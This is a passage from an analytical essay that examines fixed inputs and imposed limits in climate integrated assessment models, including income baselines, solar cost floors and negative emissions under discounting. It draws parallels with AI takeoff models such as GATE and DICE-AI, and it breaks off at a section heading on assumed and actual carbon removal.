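The income paths have a record that researchers can check. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared what happened from 2005 to 2017 with two sets of baselines, the SSPs and the older scenarios behind the IPCC's 2014 report. They split emissions into four factors:

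$$\text{CO}_2=\text{population}\times\frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}}\times\frac{\text{energy}}{\text{GDP}}\times\frac{\text{CO}_2}{\text{energy}}$$

When factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add up, so an error in the growth of emissions splits neatly into four smaller errors.

Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the older baselines and 73% of the SSP baselines. The baselines' population figures were quite accurate. Most of the error came from income per person, which grew more slowly than in every SSP baseline in every region.

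Leaving out the recession years of 2008–2009 nearly eliminates the error for rich countries, but not for much of the developing world, where the baselines were too high by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points a year and the shortfall came mostly in other years. Burgess and colleagues point to the Arab Spring, the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis. They also argue that such errors will recur, because recessions tend to be deeper than booms are high, so forecasters who project a smooth path overshoot on average. The early years of the SSP income paths relied on International Monetary Fund forecasts, which have had this bias.

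If a region grows 1 percentage point a year slower than its baseline for 15 years, it must then grow 0.75 points a year faster than the baseline for 20 years to catch up by 2040. To catch up by 2100, it must grow only 0.19 points a year faster for 80 years. Burgess and colleagues judge catching up by 2040 unlikely, but by 2100 possible.

Twelve years is a short time over which to test a scenario that runs to 2100. The comparison of emissions is also not entirely fair, because baselines leave out climate policies that governments adopted. The income comparison is harder to dismiss.

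Other economists have worried about growth being too fast. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, surveyed experts and compared their answers with a statistical model of past growth. Their median estimate was that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At one standard deviation below the median, 1.0% a year, income is 2.4 times as high after 90 years. At one above, 3.2% a year, it is 17 times as high. Christensen and colleagues concluded that there was a more than 35% chance of greenhouse gas concentrations exceeding those in RCP8.5, the highest scenario then in use.

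The growth range has held up better than the conclusion about emissions. Burgess and colleagues accept that income could exceed even the highest baseline by 2100, but point out that RCP8.5 also needs a huge expansion of coal, which they consider implausible at any rate of growth. Van Vuuren and colleagues also rule out emissions that high, citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. Widening the range of one input while leaving the others alone can produce misleading estimates, as it did with the 35% figure.

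One way to avoid this problem is to vary the inputs together. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) replaces the five scenarios that the US government had used since 2010 with a large set of possible futures in which population, income and emissions depend on one another. This set represents the uncertainty much better than five fixed paths do.

### The open climate loop

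Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers (2026), in *Climate Impacts in Scenarios*, call on modellers to test how much it matters that the scenarios leave out economic harm from warming. They explain that economic growth in most IAMs is set outside the model, so lower crop yields or workers slowed by heat can't shrink the economy as a whole. Trade between regions then offsets much of the remaining effect on emissions.

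The omission could distort scenarios at both ends of the range. The hottest scenarios might project too much warming, because climate damage could slow growth enough to reduce emissions. The coolest rely partly on forests to absorb carbon, so they might project too little warming if drought and wildfire destroy some of the trees. IAMs include the benefit that plants get from extra carbon dioxide, but they rarely include wildfire.

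Burgess and colleagues note that in SSP5-8.5, people in today's poorer regions end the century with substantially higher incomes than people in rich regions have now. Yet according to one study they cite, the warming in that scenario would make many of the same places uninhabitable. They also cite a model in which 6 °C of warming costs only 8.5% of GDP, so the size of the effect that the scenario leaves out is disputed.

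Tebaldi and colleagues think the work has become feasible. Emulators, which are fast approximations of large climate models, can now calculate the climate while an IAM runs. Some IAM teams have already subtracted climate damage from GDP, and the resulting change in emissions was large enough to affect the climate by more than its natural variability.

The obstacles are considerable, though. Nobody knows which kinds of damage matter most for emissions. IAMs usually work in steps of five or ten years and in regions the size of a subcontinent, while a flood lasts days and hits one valley. Models with perfect foresight can represent planning for gradual change but handle sudden shocks badly. Models that solve one period at a time have the opposite problem, and will leave out a reservoir even when the need for it is foreseeable. For migration, crime and damage to infrastructure, researchers lack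 data or don't understand the mechanism. It is also hard to estimate how much people will adapt. Tebaldi and colleagues concede that the range of results might become too wide to act on.

Tebaldi and colleagues propose to start with a simple test. Each IAM team would take the temperatures from a run without climate damage, use a common formula to estimate how much they would reduce GDP, and run the model again with the lower GDP. The second run would be inconsistent, because its GDP losses are based on the first run's temperatures. If emissions differ a lot between the two runs, the teams would go on to compute the climate and the economy together, step by step. If emissions hardly differ, that may not be worth doing. Tebaldi and colleagues would also keep producing scenarios without damage, so that researchers can compare them with the scenarios that include it.

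### AI as a missing driver

The SSPs predate the recent advances in AI, and none of the five storylines is about it. Carlsen and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a serious gap, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute's (SEI) summary of their commentary. They say AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, put numbers on part of the gap. They add an AI sector to DICE. The planner in their version, DICE-AI, divides output among consumption, ordinary investment and AI investment. More AI output then speeds up productivity growth:

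$$\frac{A_{t+1}-A_t}{A_t}=g_{\text{base}}+\theta\,(y-y_{\text{base}})\,A_t^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is productivity and $g_{\text{base}}$ is its growth in the original DICE, which is still exogenous. AI output, $y$, is endogenous, and $y_{\text{base}}$ is the AI output that DICE already implies. The constant $\theta$ sets how strongly AI affects growth, and the last term represents new ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances.

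AI also automates work, which raises the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Its data centres emit more carbon per dollar of capital than the rest of the economy. But AI helps other industries cut emissions at no extra cost and helps people adapt, for instance through better flood warnings. At 3 °C of warming, this adaptation could eventually reduce climate damage from 3.12% to 1.81% of output.

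Ye and colleagues model two cases. If AI resembles earlier information technology, income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. If AI resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1% a year by 2100. Without AI, growth slows to 1.8%.

Compounded at a constant rate for 75 years, growth of 1.8% a year multiplies income by 3.8, 2.1% by 4.8 and 4.1% by 20. The actual gap in income is smaller, because growth in the model reaches 4.1% only late in the century. The calculation still shows why a scenario designer can treat the first kind of AI as a modest correction to an SSP, while the second kind takes the world outside the range the designer had in mind.

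If climate policy stays weak, the first case adds 0.1 °C of warming by 2100 and the second adds 0.8 °C, for a total of 4.2 °C. Yearly emissions in 2100 rise from 62 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 76 billion in the first case and 111 billion in the second. AI could in principle cancel out its own effect by making the rest of the economy cleaner, but it would have to cut the carbon emitted per dollar of output by about 28% in the first case and 90% in the second.

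The 0.8 °C depends on another fixed input, policy. In the weak-policy runs, the average carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year to about $43 in 2100, with or without transformative AI. When Ye and colleagues let the planner choose the carbon price, it reaches $557 in the world without transformative AI, and net emissions fall to zero by 2100. A real government would probably do something in between. A much richer electorate facing 4 °C of warming might well accept a higher price than earlier generations did, so 0.8 °C is better read as the result of failing to respond than as the likely effect of AI.

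### What AI models hold fixed

Models of AI-driven growth also have fixed inputs, such as population and non-AI productivity in GATE, the number of workers in Davidson's takeoff model, and the leading company's computing power in the AI Futures Project's model. None of the three includes wars, financial crises or government responses to AI. The comparison with the SSPs is an inference from how these models work, and their builders do not make it.

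Takeoff models can accumulate the kind of error that Burgess and colleagues found even over a short horizon, because the inputs that matter in them grow much faster than GDP. An error of 1 percentage point in annual economic growth changes income by only 3% in three years. But if a modeller assumes that a company's computing power triples every year and it only doubles, the model overestimates it by a factor of 7.6 after five years. With an error of 1 point a year, the SSP income paths would take two centuries to be that far off.

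Evidence on the other fixed inputs comes from a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked them to forecast the US economy, first with no assumption about AI progress and then assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median forecast without the assumption was GDP growth of 2.5% a year. With rapid AI progress, economists expected 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults in the workforce to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and respondents attributed roughly half of the fall to AI. A model that takes the workforce as a fixed input cannot represent this effect of AI on employment.

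The economists' 3.5% forecast is far below GATE's growth rates for the transition, which are about 6% a year or more. Part of the gap may come from what the models leave out. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and policy responses, among other reasons, for expecting growth close to past trends. They may be wrong, because their forecasts lean on historical growth rates, and history contains no example of machines that can do most human work. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. This is a problem for takeoff models, because most of their detail concerns the arrival.

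Wars and crises are harder to include because nobody can predict when they will happen. But the record of climate scenarios suggests that leaving them out biases income projections upwards. Income fell short of the baselines partly because of revolutions and recessions, which no equally large favourable events offset. A takeoff model that assumes chip factories never stop working probably has a similar bias towards early dates.

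### Does it help to compute the inputs?

The natural remedy is to calculate the fixed inputs within the model, so that population responds to income, growth responds to warming, and policy responds to AI. A sceptic can object that modellers still have to decide how strongly growth responds to warming, and that this number may be as uncertain as the growth path it replaces.

DICE-AI is a good test because it computes part of the growth path instead of taking it all as an input. The sceptic is right about the level of growth. Ye and colleagues chose the parameters for the first case to match economists' published estimates. Direct evidence was scarce for the second, so they chose values that give growth like that of past industrial revolutions. The model computes 4.1% because they set it up to. They also ran 2,000 simulations with random inputs, but these vary AI's effects on emissions and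 adaptation, not its effect on growth. The bands around the warming figures therefore leave out the largest uncertainty, which appears only as the gap between the two cases.

But a fixed path also relies on a guess, that warming has no effect on growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that income would grow by 2% a year in a stable climate and that warming averages 2 °C over the next 75 years. With a fixed path, income rises 4.4-fold. If each degree takes 0.1 percentage points off annual growth, income rises 3.8-fold, and if each degree takes off 0.5 points, it rises only 2.1-fold. Zero is easy to explain, but a modeller who can't choose between 0.1 and 0.5 has no other reason to prefer it.

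A model that calculates economic growth, instead of taking it as a fixed input, can also show how policy changes growth. In DICE-AI, a strict climate policy increases investment in AI even though AI adds to emissions, because warming would otherwise destroy much of what AI produces. In the industrial-revolution case, the planner invests 12.7% of output in AI in 2100 with a 2 °C limit, compared with 5.1% under weak policy. The exact figures depend on the chosen parameters.

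The case for making an input endogenous is strongest when a model is used to study how one variable affects another, and weakest when it is used to project a variable's level in 2100. Adding a feedback loop can also break a model, which is why Epoch AI holds productivity outside AI constant in GATE.

The simple test that Tebaldi and colleagues propose for climate damage would also suit AI models, although they don't suggest this use. It can be applied to the workforce in GATE. If AI causes half of the fall from 62% to 55%, it removes about 6% of workers. GATE's output equation gives labour an exponent of 0.65, so with everything else unchanged, output falls by less than 4%. At the growth rates GATE produces, the economy makes up that loss within about eight months, so modellers can keep the workforce fixed when projecting output.

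Policy also shouldn't be treated as a fixed input, because AI's effects can change it. The fall in the US workforce that Karger and colleagues' respondents attribute to AI amounts to around 10 million jobs, and the government might well respond by restricting AI. If the restrictions slowed the growth of computing power from tripling to doubling each year, the country would have 87% less computing power after five years than the model assumed.

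## Technology costs, learning curves and imposed limits

In an IAM, population and income largely determine how much energy people use, and technology costs determine where that energy comes from. A cost-minimising solver selects solar power if it is projected to be cheap, and other sources if not. In the 2010s, modellers got the cost of solar power badly wrong. Critics blamed much of the error on limits that the modellers had added by hand, and AI scenario models contain similar limits.

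### Wright's law

Many IAMs calculate future technology costs with Wright's law, which links the cost of a product to the total amount of it that people have ever made:

$$c=c_0\left(\frac{z}{z_0}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one unit, $z$ is cumulative production, and $c_0$ and $z_0$ are their starting values. Each doubling of $z$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore $1-2^{-b}$.

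At a learning rate of 20%, $b$ is about 0.32, and a tenfold rise in cumulative production cuts the cost by 52%, to 48% of its starting value. If the modeller adds a floor cost, a minimum below which the modelled cost cannot fall, at 70% of the starting value, the cut stops at 30%. Cumulative production has only tripled by then, and further production has no effect on the modelled cost.

### The solar record

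*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known test of these projections. It covers 2,905 projections of the investment cost of solar power, which nine IAM teams had made for a joint comparison of their models. On average, the projected cost fell by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, or 23% in total. The real cost fell by 15% a year, or 80% in total. No projection had the cost falling by as much as 6% a year, so even the most optimistic one did not halve it over the decade.

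The teams published these results around 2014 but started their projections from 2010, so several years of the fall had already happened by publication. Weak climate policy in the scenarios doesn't explain the error either, because the projections Way and colleagues plotted from the scenarios with the strictest policy and the fastest technical progress were also far too high. So were the projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2010, J. Doyne Farmer, one of Way's co-authors, and three other researchers published a forecast using only Wright's law. Their forecast came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of these projections.

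One good forecast could be luck, so the larger hindcast behind the method matters more. (In a hindcast, researchers give a model only past data and compare its output with what followed.) The method treats Wright's law as a trend with random shocks around it:

$$\Delta\log c_t=-b\,\Delta\log z_t+u_t+0.19\,u_{t-1}$$

The left side is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost, $u_t$ is this year's shock, and the last term carries over part of the previous year's shock. Researchers estimated $b$ and the typical size of the shocks from data up to some past date, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this about 6,000 times across 50 technologies. The errors were about as large as the method predicted. But the forecasts used the production figures that actually followed, which a forecaster would not have at the time. The tests are therefore good evidence that costs follow production,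 but they don't show whether anyone can predict production.

Way and colleagues then used the method to estimate the cost of three scenarios for the world's energy system, all providing the same energy services. In a fast transition fossil fuels disappear by about 2050, in a slower one they disappear by about 2070, and in the third scenario they remain dominant. The fast transition has an expected cost of 5.9 trillion dollars a year in 2050, compared with 6.3 trillion if fossil fuels remain dominant, even though it requires 140 billion a year more for power grids. Over the whole period to 2070, it saves about 12 trillion dollars at a discount rate of 1.4% and 5 trillion at 5%, before counting any damage from warming. It has about an 80% chance of being cheaper than staying with fossil fuels. The IPCC, by contrast, had estimated in its 2022 report that a good chance of staying below 2 °C would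 cost 1.3–2.7% of GDP in 2050.

The 80% covers only uncertainty about costs. Way and colleagues wrote the three deployment paths themselves. In the fast one, solar, wind and batteries keep growing at close to their historical rates for another decade, and Way and colleagues think this growth will probably need policy support. A reader could therefore accept every cost curve in the paper and still doubt the savings, because governments may not provide that support.

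### Why modellers add floors and growth limits

IAM teams knew about Wright's law, and they imposed the limits because of the problems it causes in a solver. Building solar panels makes them cheaper, which is a reason to build more. A simulated planner with perfect foresight knows in 2020 how cheap solar power would be in 2050 after a large enough programme, so it starts the programme at once, on a scale no real industry could manage. This feedback also creates many local optima (solutions better than any close to them), so the solver may return a poor one. Modellers prevent both problems by capping how fast a technology can grow and setting a floor on its cost.

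Modellers have had little evidence for where to set floor costs, the limits below which a model does not let a technology's cost fall. Way and colleagues list nine models or model families with floor costs, including REMIND, MESSAGE and GCAM, and found no hard evidence for the values in the papers they checked. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below floors that modellers published between 1997 and 2020. Newer versions of the same model then use a lower floor, usually with little explanation of the new value. In many models the cost also approaches the floor gradually, so the floor slows the decline long before the cost reaches it.

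Compared with the learning curve alone, a cost floor can only raise a technology's projected cost. A growth cap can only reduce how much people build, which also raises the cost because less building means less learning. If some teams set their learning rates too high and others too low, averaging across models partly cancels the errors. But if all the teams set their limits too tight, the limits bias every model toward higher costs or less building, and averaging doesn't remove that bias.

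Some cost floors have a reason behind them. Way and colleagues accept one for energy crops, because farmers will grow food instead if energy crops pay less. The cost of coal power likewise can't fall below the cost of the coal. The case for a solar floor based on the price of its power electronics is much weaker, because power electronics have their own learning curve.

### The modellers' side, and newer costs

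Defenders of IAMs usually reply that the results are projections, not forecasts. Solar power should be expensive in a scenario where the world builds little of it, so a high cost there is not a flaw in the model.

A newer test is not open to this reply. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, took about 570 projections by 13 IAMs from the database behind the IPCC's 2022 report. For each one, they forecast the cost of solar at the capacity the scenario itself has in 2040. The IAM's cost was above their median forecast in 85% of cases, and no model's cost fell in the lowest 15% of the forecast range. Some scenarios had less solar power in 2040 than the world has today. For wind, the IAMs did well, with costs spread fairly evenly around the median forecast.

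Baumgärtner and Farmer also found that many of the scenarios start from outdated solar costs. When they corrected the starting values, most of the IAM projections lined up with their median forecast. This means the newer models' equations are mostly sound but their data are old, which weakens the claim that floors and growth caps are the main problem, at least for this generation of models. Old data are easy to replace, and some teams have done it. Costs in REMIND 2.1 were already close to the forecasts, and Bauer and Baumstark of the REMIND team co-wrote a 2022 study of how cheaper renewables affect low-emission scenarios. Farmer, who co-wrote both critical papers, now says that IAM costs are much closer to the statistical forecasts than they used to be. His remaining complaint is that the models cover too narrow a range.

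In the same work, Baumgärtner and Farmer found what appears to be a real floor on the cost of wind power. They split the cost of each technology into the main equipment and everything else, such as wiring, foundations, labour and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of wind have not fallen in almost three decades, probably because bigger turbines are harder to install. If those trends continue, wind power will cost about 43 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never much less than 35, while solar will cost about 8 in 2050. In 2022, Way and colleagues, including Farmer, had written that they knew of no evidence for floor costs. The wind floor comes from the data, and it would fall if installation started to get cheaper. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion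 and improvement*, adds that the cost of materials probably sets some floors too.

The statistical method does not predict that every technology will get cheaper. Way and colleagues point out that most technologies hardly improve. After inflation, coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Carbon capture and storage has been in commercial use in oil fields for 50 years, and its cost has not fallen. A model in which carbon capture gets steadily cheaper while solar power reaches a cost floor therefore reverses the historical pattern. However, carbon capture is still a tiny industry that has gone through few doublings, so its past costs are weaker evidence of what would happen after a large expansion.

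### Is solar growth slowing?

Under Wright's law, costs keep falling quickly only while production keeps growing quickly, and solar installations are expected to fall in 2026. Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects the world to install 547 gigawatts this year, down from 634 in 2025, and calls it the first fall in more than a decade. The consultancy GlobalData dates the previous fall to 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). The research company BloombergNEF expects 556 gigawatts, down from the 649 it forecast in August. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that this is BloombergNEF's third cut of the year. Most of the drop is in China, where developers must now sell their power on the market instead of receiving a fixed price.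 Several large markets also have more power at midday than they can use. The IEA and BloombergNEF both expect installations to start growing again in 2027, but slowly, reaching roughly 630–660 gigawatts in 2030.

One bad year is weak evidence of where growth will end. New technologies tend to follow an S-curve, in which growth is exponential at first and then levels off, and it is hard to tell from the early part how high the curve will go. Baumgärtner's thesis re-examined models that appeared to show solar and wind levelling off and found that many of the results were not robust. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, shows that the standard way of fitting such curves underestimates the final level, sometimes even when a technology has completed 30% of its growth. His own median forecast, based on 120 past technologies, is that solar will supply about 80 petawatt-hours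 a year by 2050. That is roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, and more than solar supplies in nearly all the scenarios in the IPCC's 2022 report. His forecast for wind is lower than in many of those scenarios.

The 90% range for solar runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, so few single-year results could fall outside it. All four of these Oxford studies also come from one research institute and share methods and people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

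The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of building a large solar plant was still falling in 2025, for the fifteenth year, and had dropped 88% since 2010 (Kizhakedath, 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*).

The slowdown could settle an old argument over whether Wright's law predicts costs better than a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year however much people produce. Past data have not separated the two laws because they give the same answer when production grows at a steady exponential rate. Their predictions differ when growth slows. The IEA expects 3,600 gigawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The world had about 2,400 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the total would grow 2.5-fold. With a 20% learning rate, Wright's law then gives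 a cost cut of about 26% over the six years, while Moore's law at 12% a year gives 54%.

The difference matters for policy because a government can wait for cheap solar panels if costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, but somebody has to buy the expensive ones first if costs fall with cumulative production, as in Wright's law. Way and colleagues prefer Wright's law but concede that production may only be correlated with the research and effort that actually lower costs.

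### The same kinds of assumption in GATE

Of the AI models described earlier, GATE models computing in the most detail, so it is the best place to look for counterparts. The comparisons here are inferences from its equations, not Epoch AI's own.

The price of computing is the closest equivalent in AI scenario models to the price of a solar panel. *GATE* starts from Nvidia's H100 chip, which gives about $10^{18}$ operations a year for each dollar of its price. This figure at first grows by 27.5% a year, so an operation gets about 22% cheaper each year. In GATE's equation, the improvement depends only on research spending, not on how many chips have been made. If mass production also makes chips cheaper, as Wright's law would suggest, GATE overstates the price of computing during an investment boom, and the changes it projects come too slowly.

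Rushed buying, by contrast, raises chip costs in GATE, and the penalty rises steeply with speed. With illustrative values (an exponent of 3 and an adjustment time of one year), expanding the world's stock at 30% a year makes each chip cost 1.3 times the normal price, and expanding it at 200% a year makes each one cost 4.3 times as much. Solar went through a similar squeeze in the mid-2000s, when inputs ran short, and then had its decade of 15% annual falls. In GATE the penalty for a given speed never eases, however long suppliers have had to prepare. If that assumption is wrong, it probably also makes the results too slow.

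Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. The 2020 to 2024 studies that Epoch AI cites found that the computing power needed to reach the same test score halves every 9 to 16 months. Over five years, that range gives gains of between 13-fold and 100-fold. GATE's starting rate of 70% a year amounts to a halving every 12 months, near the middle of the range. METR estimated in 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. That estimate covers more than algorithms, but it suggests that a rate in the middle of the older range is now too low.

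### Ceilings that bind from the first year

GATE's ceilings on hardware and software efficiency are the equivalent of floor costs, and both work through the same brake. For software, which starts at an efficiency of 1, it is

$$\text{growth rate}=\text{unlimited growth rate}\times\frac{\log S_{\max}-\log S}{\log S_{\max}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling. With a ceiling of 10,000, growth has halved by the time efficiency reaches 100. The brake starts to work as soon as efficiency rises above 1, just as a cost that glides towards its floor slows down early. The table shows how much this matters if the unlimited growth rate stays at GATE's initial 70% a year. In the full model that rate also changes with research spending and with the difficulty of finding new ideas, so these are not GATE's own results.

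| Ceiling on software efficiency | Efficiency after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (lowest setting) | 10 | 26 |
| 10,000 (default in the parameter table) | 18 | 135 |
| 100,000 (default in the explanation) | 20 | 190 |
| 100 million (highest setting) | 24 | 338 |
| None | 33 | 1,097 |

Without a ceiling, software would be about 1,100 times as efficient after ten years, far below the default ceiling of 10,000. The default still removes almost nine-tenths of that gain, and a ceiling of 100 million removes more than two-thirds. Most of the effect therefore comes from how the model slows progress well before software reaches the ceiling, so setting a very high ceiling does not remove the slowdown. Epoch AI chose the shape of this slowdown for flexibility and did not estimate it from data.

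The software ceiling is also cautious by the standard of Epoch AI's own arguments. Epoch AI compares a leading image classifier with a theoretical minimum for the same task and finds room for a 10-billion-fold gain. It also compares the computing that a human brain does in 30 years with Davidson's estimate of what it would take to train human-level AI, and finds room for a trillion-fold gain. Finally, it notes that software improved about 10,000-fold in the decade after 2014 and supposes that it could do so again. Both defaults are close to this lowest figure, and users can't choose anything near the other two. Caution is reasonable, because researchers may not find all the gains that are theoretically possible. But if the defaults are wrong, they are more likely to be too low, which would make GATE's projections too slow.

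The hardware ceiling is better supported, because it starts from physics. Epoch AI takes an estimate of how many operations today's type of chip could ever perform per joule of energy, divides it by the price of energy, and spreads the result over ten years of use. This gives $10^{23}$ operations a year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. The calculation assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 1 cent. Baumgärtner and Farmer's solar forecast for 2050 is slightly below 1 cent, but that is the cost at the solar farm and excludes the storage a data centre needs to run at night. If electricity stayed at 10 cents, the ceiling would be ten times lower. It would be about 16 times lower if chips had to work at 16-bit precision instead of the less exact 4-bit precision assumed by default. Neither change makes much difference over the period that people use GATE to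 study. With the growth rate before the ceiling slows it held at 27.5%, hardware after 20 years is 79 times as efficient under the default ceiling, 63 times under one ten times lower and 59 times under one 16 times lower.

### Limits that GATE leaves out

For power and data, the likely error is in the opposite direction. GATE's only absolute limit on power use is a cap on waste heat, set at 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. That is about 14,000 petawatt-hours a year, or more than 170 times all the useful energy the world consumes today by Wagenvoort's figure. Long before power use reached that limit, new power stations would have to be built and connected to the grid. The model represents that delay only through its general penalty for buying chips quickly, and it omits training data altogether. If either power or data runs short, GATE's projections are too fast.

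So GATE has ceilings that probably slow its projections too much and omissions that probably speed them up. This is better than the old solar projections, whose limits all pushed in one direction, but there is no reason to expect GATE's errors to cancel. They also act at different times, since the limit on software applies from the start and a power shortage appears only once data centres have grown large. In the AI Futures Project's model, such errors are harder to identify because any assumption about chips or electricity is already included in a single input, the leading company's computing power.

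### Extending a curve too far

Nuclear power is the standard warning against extrapolating exponential growth without limits, as an AI modeller might do after seeing the solar record. In the 1970s it grew about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have grown recently, and then it levelled off. Way and colleagues argue that the newer technologies differ because their costs have fallen throughout, whereas nuclear costs rose. That suggests modellers can trust rapid growth more when unit costs are also falling.

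Falling costs do not remove every limit on growth. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then, however cheap they become. Spending on AI computing has a similar limit. It was about 0.2% of world output when Epoch AI launched GATE. If it doubled every year while world output stayed constant, it would equal world output in nine years. A model that extends such a growth rate for a decade is wrong whatever happens to chips or algorithms.

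Limits of this last kind are safe to include because they come from arithmetic and have a date attached. If a floor or ceiling rests on judgement instead, the modeller can split the cost into parts and see which have stopped falling, as Baumgärtner and Farmer did for wind. Where the data do not allow that, as with the software ceiling, the modeller can publish a second result without the limit alongside the main one. Readers of the solar projections never had that second result, which would have shown them how much of the high projected cost came from the limits.

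## Negative emissions and other solutions assumed to arrive later

IAMs underestimated solar power, but critics say they are too optimistic about negative emissions, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Most of the removal in the models comes from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and its operator captures the carbon dioxide and pumps it underground.

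*Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) examined the scenarios behind the IPCC's report of that year. In 101 of the 116 scenarios consistent with staying below 2 °C, the world removes more carbon dioxide than it emits at some point after 2050. BECCS alone removes 2–10 billion tonnes a year in 2050. Over the century it often removes up to 1,000 billion tonnes, which roughly doubles the amount people can emit.

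### Why the models choose removal, and choose it late

A typical run has a carbon budget for the whole century. Only the total counts, so a tonne removed in 2075 cancels a tonne emitted in 2025. The solver then compares the cost of not emitting the tonne with the discounted cost of removing it later. If removal costs 200 dollars a tonne and happens in 50 years, its cost today at a discount rate $r$ is

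$$\frac{200}{(1+r)^{50}}$$

which is about 17 dollars at 5% and 122 dollars at 1%. Suppose that avoiding the emission now would cost 50 dollars. At 5% the solver emits the tonne and schedules its removal, and at 1% it makes the cut now.

Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019) report in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* that large IAMs use discount rates of 5–6%. They ran one such model, WITCH, with rates from 1% to 8%. When the model had a carbon budget of 1,000 billion tonnes and could use both BECCS and machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, lowering the rate from 5% to 2% reduced net removal over the century from 46% of the budget to 16%, or by about 300 billion tonnes.

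The carbon price explains most of this. In the cheapest plan, the discounted carbon price is the same in every year, because otherwise the planner could save money by moving some cuts to a cheaper year. The undiscounted price therefore rises at about the discount rate. In WITCH, it rises from $21 a tonne in 2020 to $1,093 in 2100 with a 5% discount rate, and from $55 to $289 with a 2% rate. By interpolation, a removal plant that costs $200 a tonne breaks even in about 2066 at the higher rate and in the early 2080s at the lower one. At the higher rate, removal methods that cost $1,000 a tonne are also worth using by 2100.

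At 2% the world reaches net-zero emissions in 2079 instead of 2072, because deeper cuts in the early decades leave more of the budget for the later ones. A late net-zero date therefore does not always mean that a policy is weak.

The 46% figure depends on WITCH and its generous assumptions about removal. Scenarios with a similar budget from five models in the SSP database average 14%. Across all of Emmerling and colleagues' runs, raising the discount rate by one percentage point increases net removal as a share of the budget by 7 percentage points, while making both removal technologies available increases it by 54. Whether the modeller allows removal therefore matters more than the discount rate.

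Modellers chose a discount rate of 5–6% because it is in line with market interest rates, and a model of what investors will build should use a rate like the one they face. But in practice IAMs use the same rate to determine how much of the emission cuts and carbon removal today's generation leaves to later ones. Emmerling and colleagues recommend a rate nearer 2% for that purpose, partly because standard runs leave out the damage that extra warming does before carbon removal reverses it.

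Small models also rely on removal when the target is strict. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) describes many runs of DICE with different assumptions about the climate. In more than half of the runs that met a 1.5 °C target, removal rose to the model's ceiling, which left net emissions at minus 23 billion tonnes a year in 2100. The researchers warn that this may be impossible in practice.

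### What foresight and a single planner add

Discounting makes late removal look cheap, and perfect foresight makes it look safe, because the planner in the model knows in 2025 that removal will work in 2075 and what it will cost. A planner with doubts would also weigh the cost of failure. Suppose that if removal fails, the only remaining remedy costs 1,000 dollars a tonne in 50 years, an invented figure. Discounted at 5%, that is 87 dollars today. Waiting then costs 17 dollars if removal works and 87 if it fails, while cutting now costs 50, so the planner still waits unless the chance of failure is above 47%. At 3%, waiting costs 46 dollars if removal works and 228 if it fails, so a 2.5% chance of failure is enough to make cutting now the better choice.

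A high discount rate therefore shrinks the cost of failure as well as the cost of removal, and adding uncertainty to a model may change little if the rate stays at 5%. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds that the policies that hold up under many different assumptions are strict and precautionary. This finding survives a higher discount rate, but according to the paper, a high enough rate would probably weaken it by shrinking the worst damages.

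Assuming a single planner also hides the risk that later governments won't pay for removal. In the model, the decision-maker who emits a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2025 always pays to remove it in 2075. In reality, the governments of 2075 would have to pay to remove carbon dioxide that other people emitted, with no immediate benefit to their own voters.

### Assumed and actual removal

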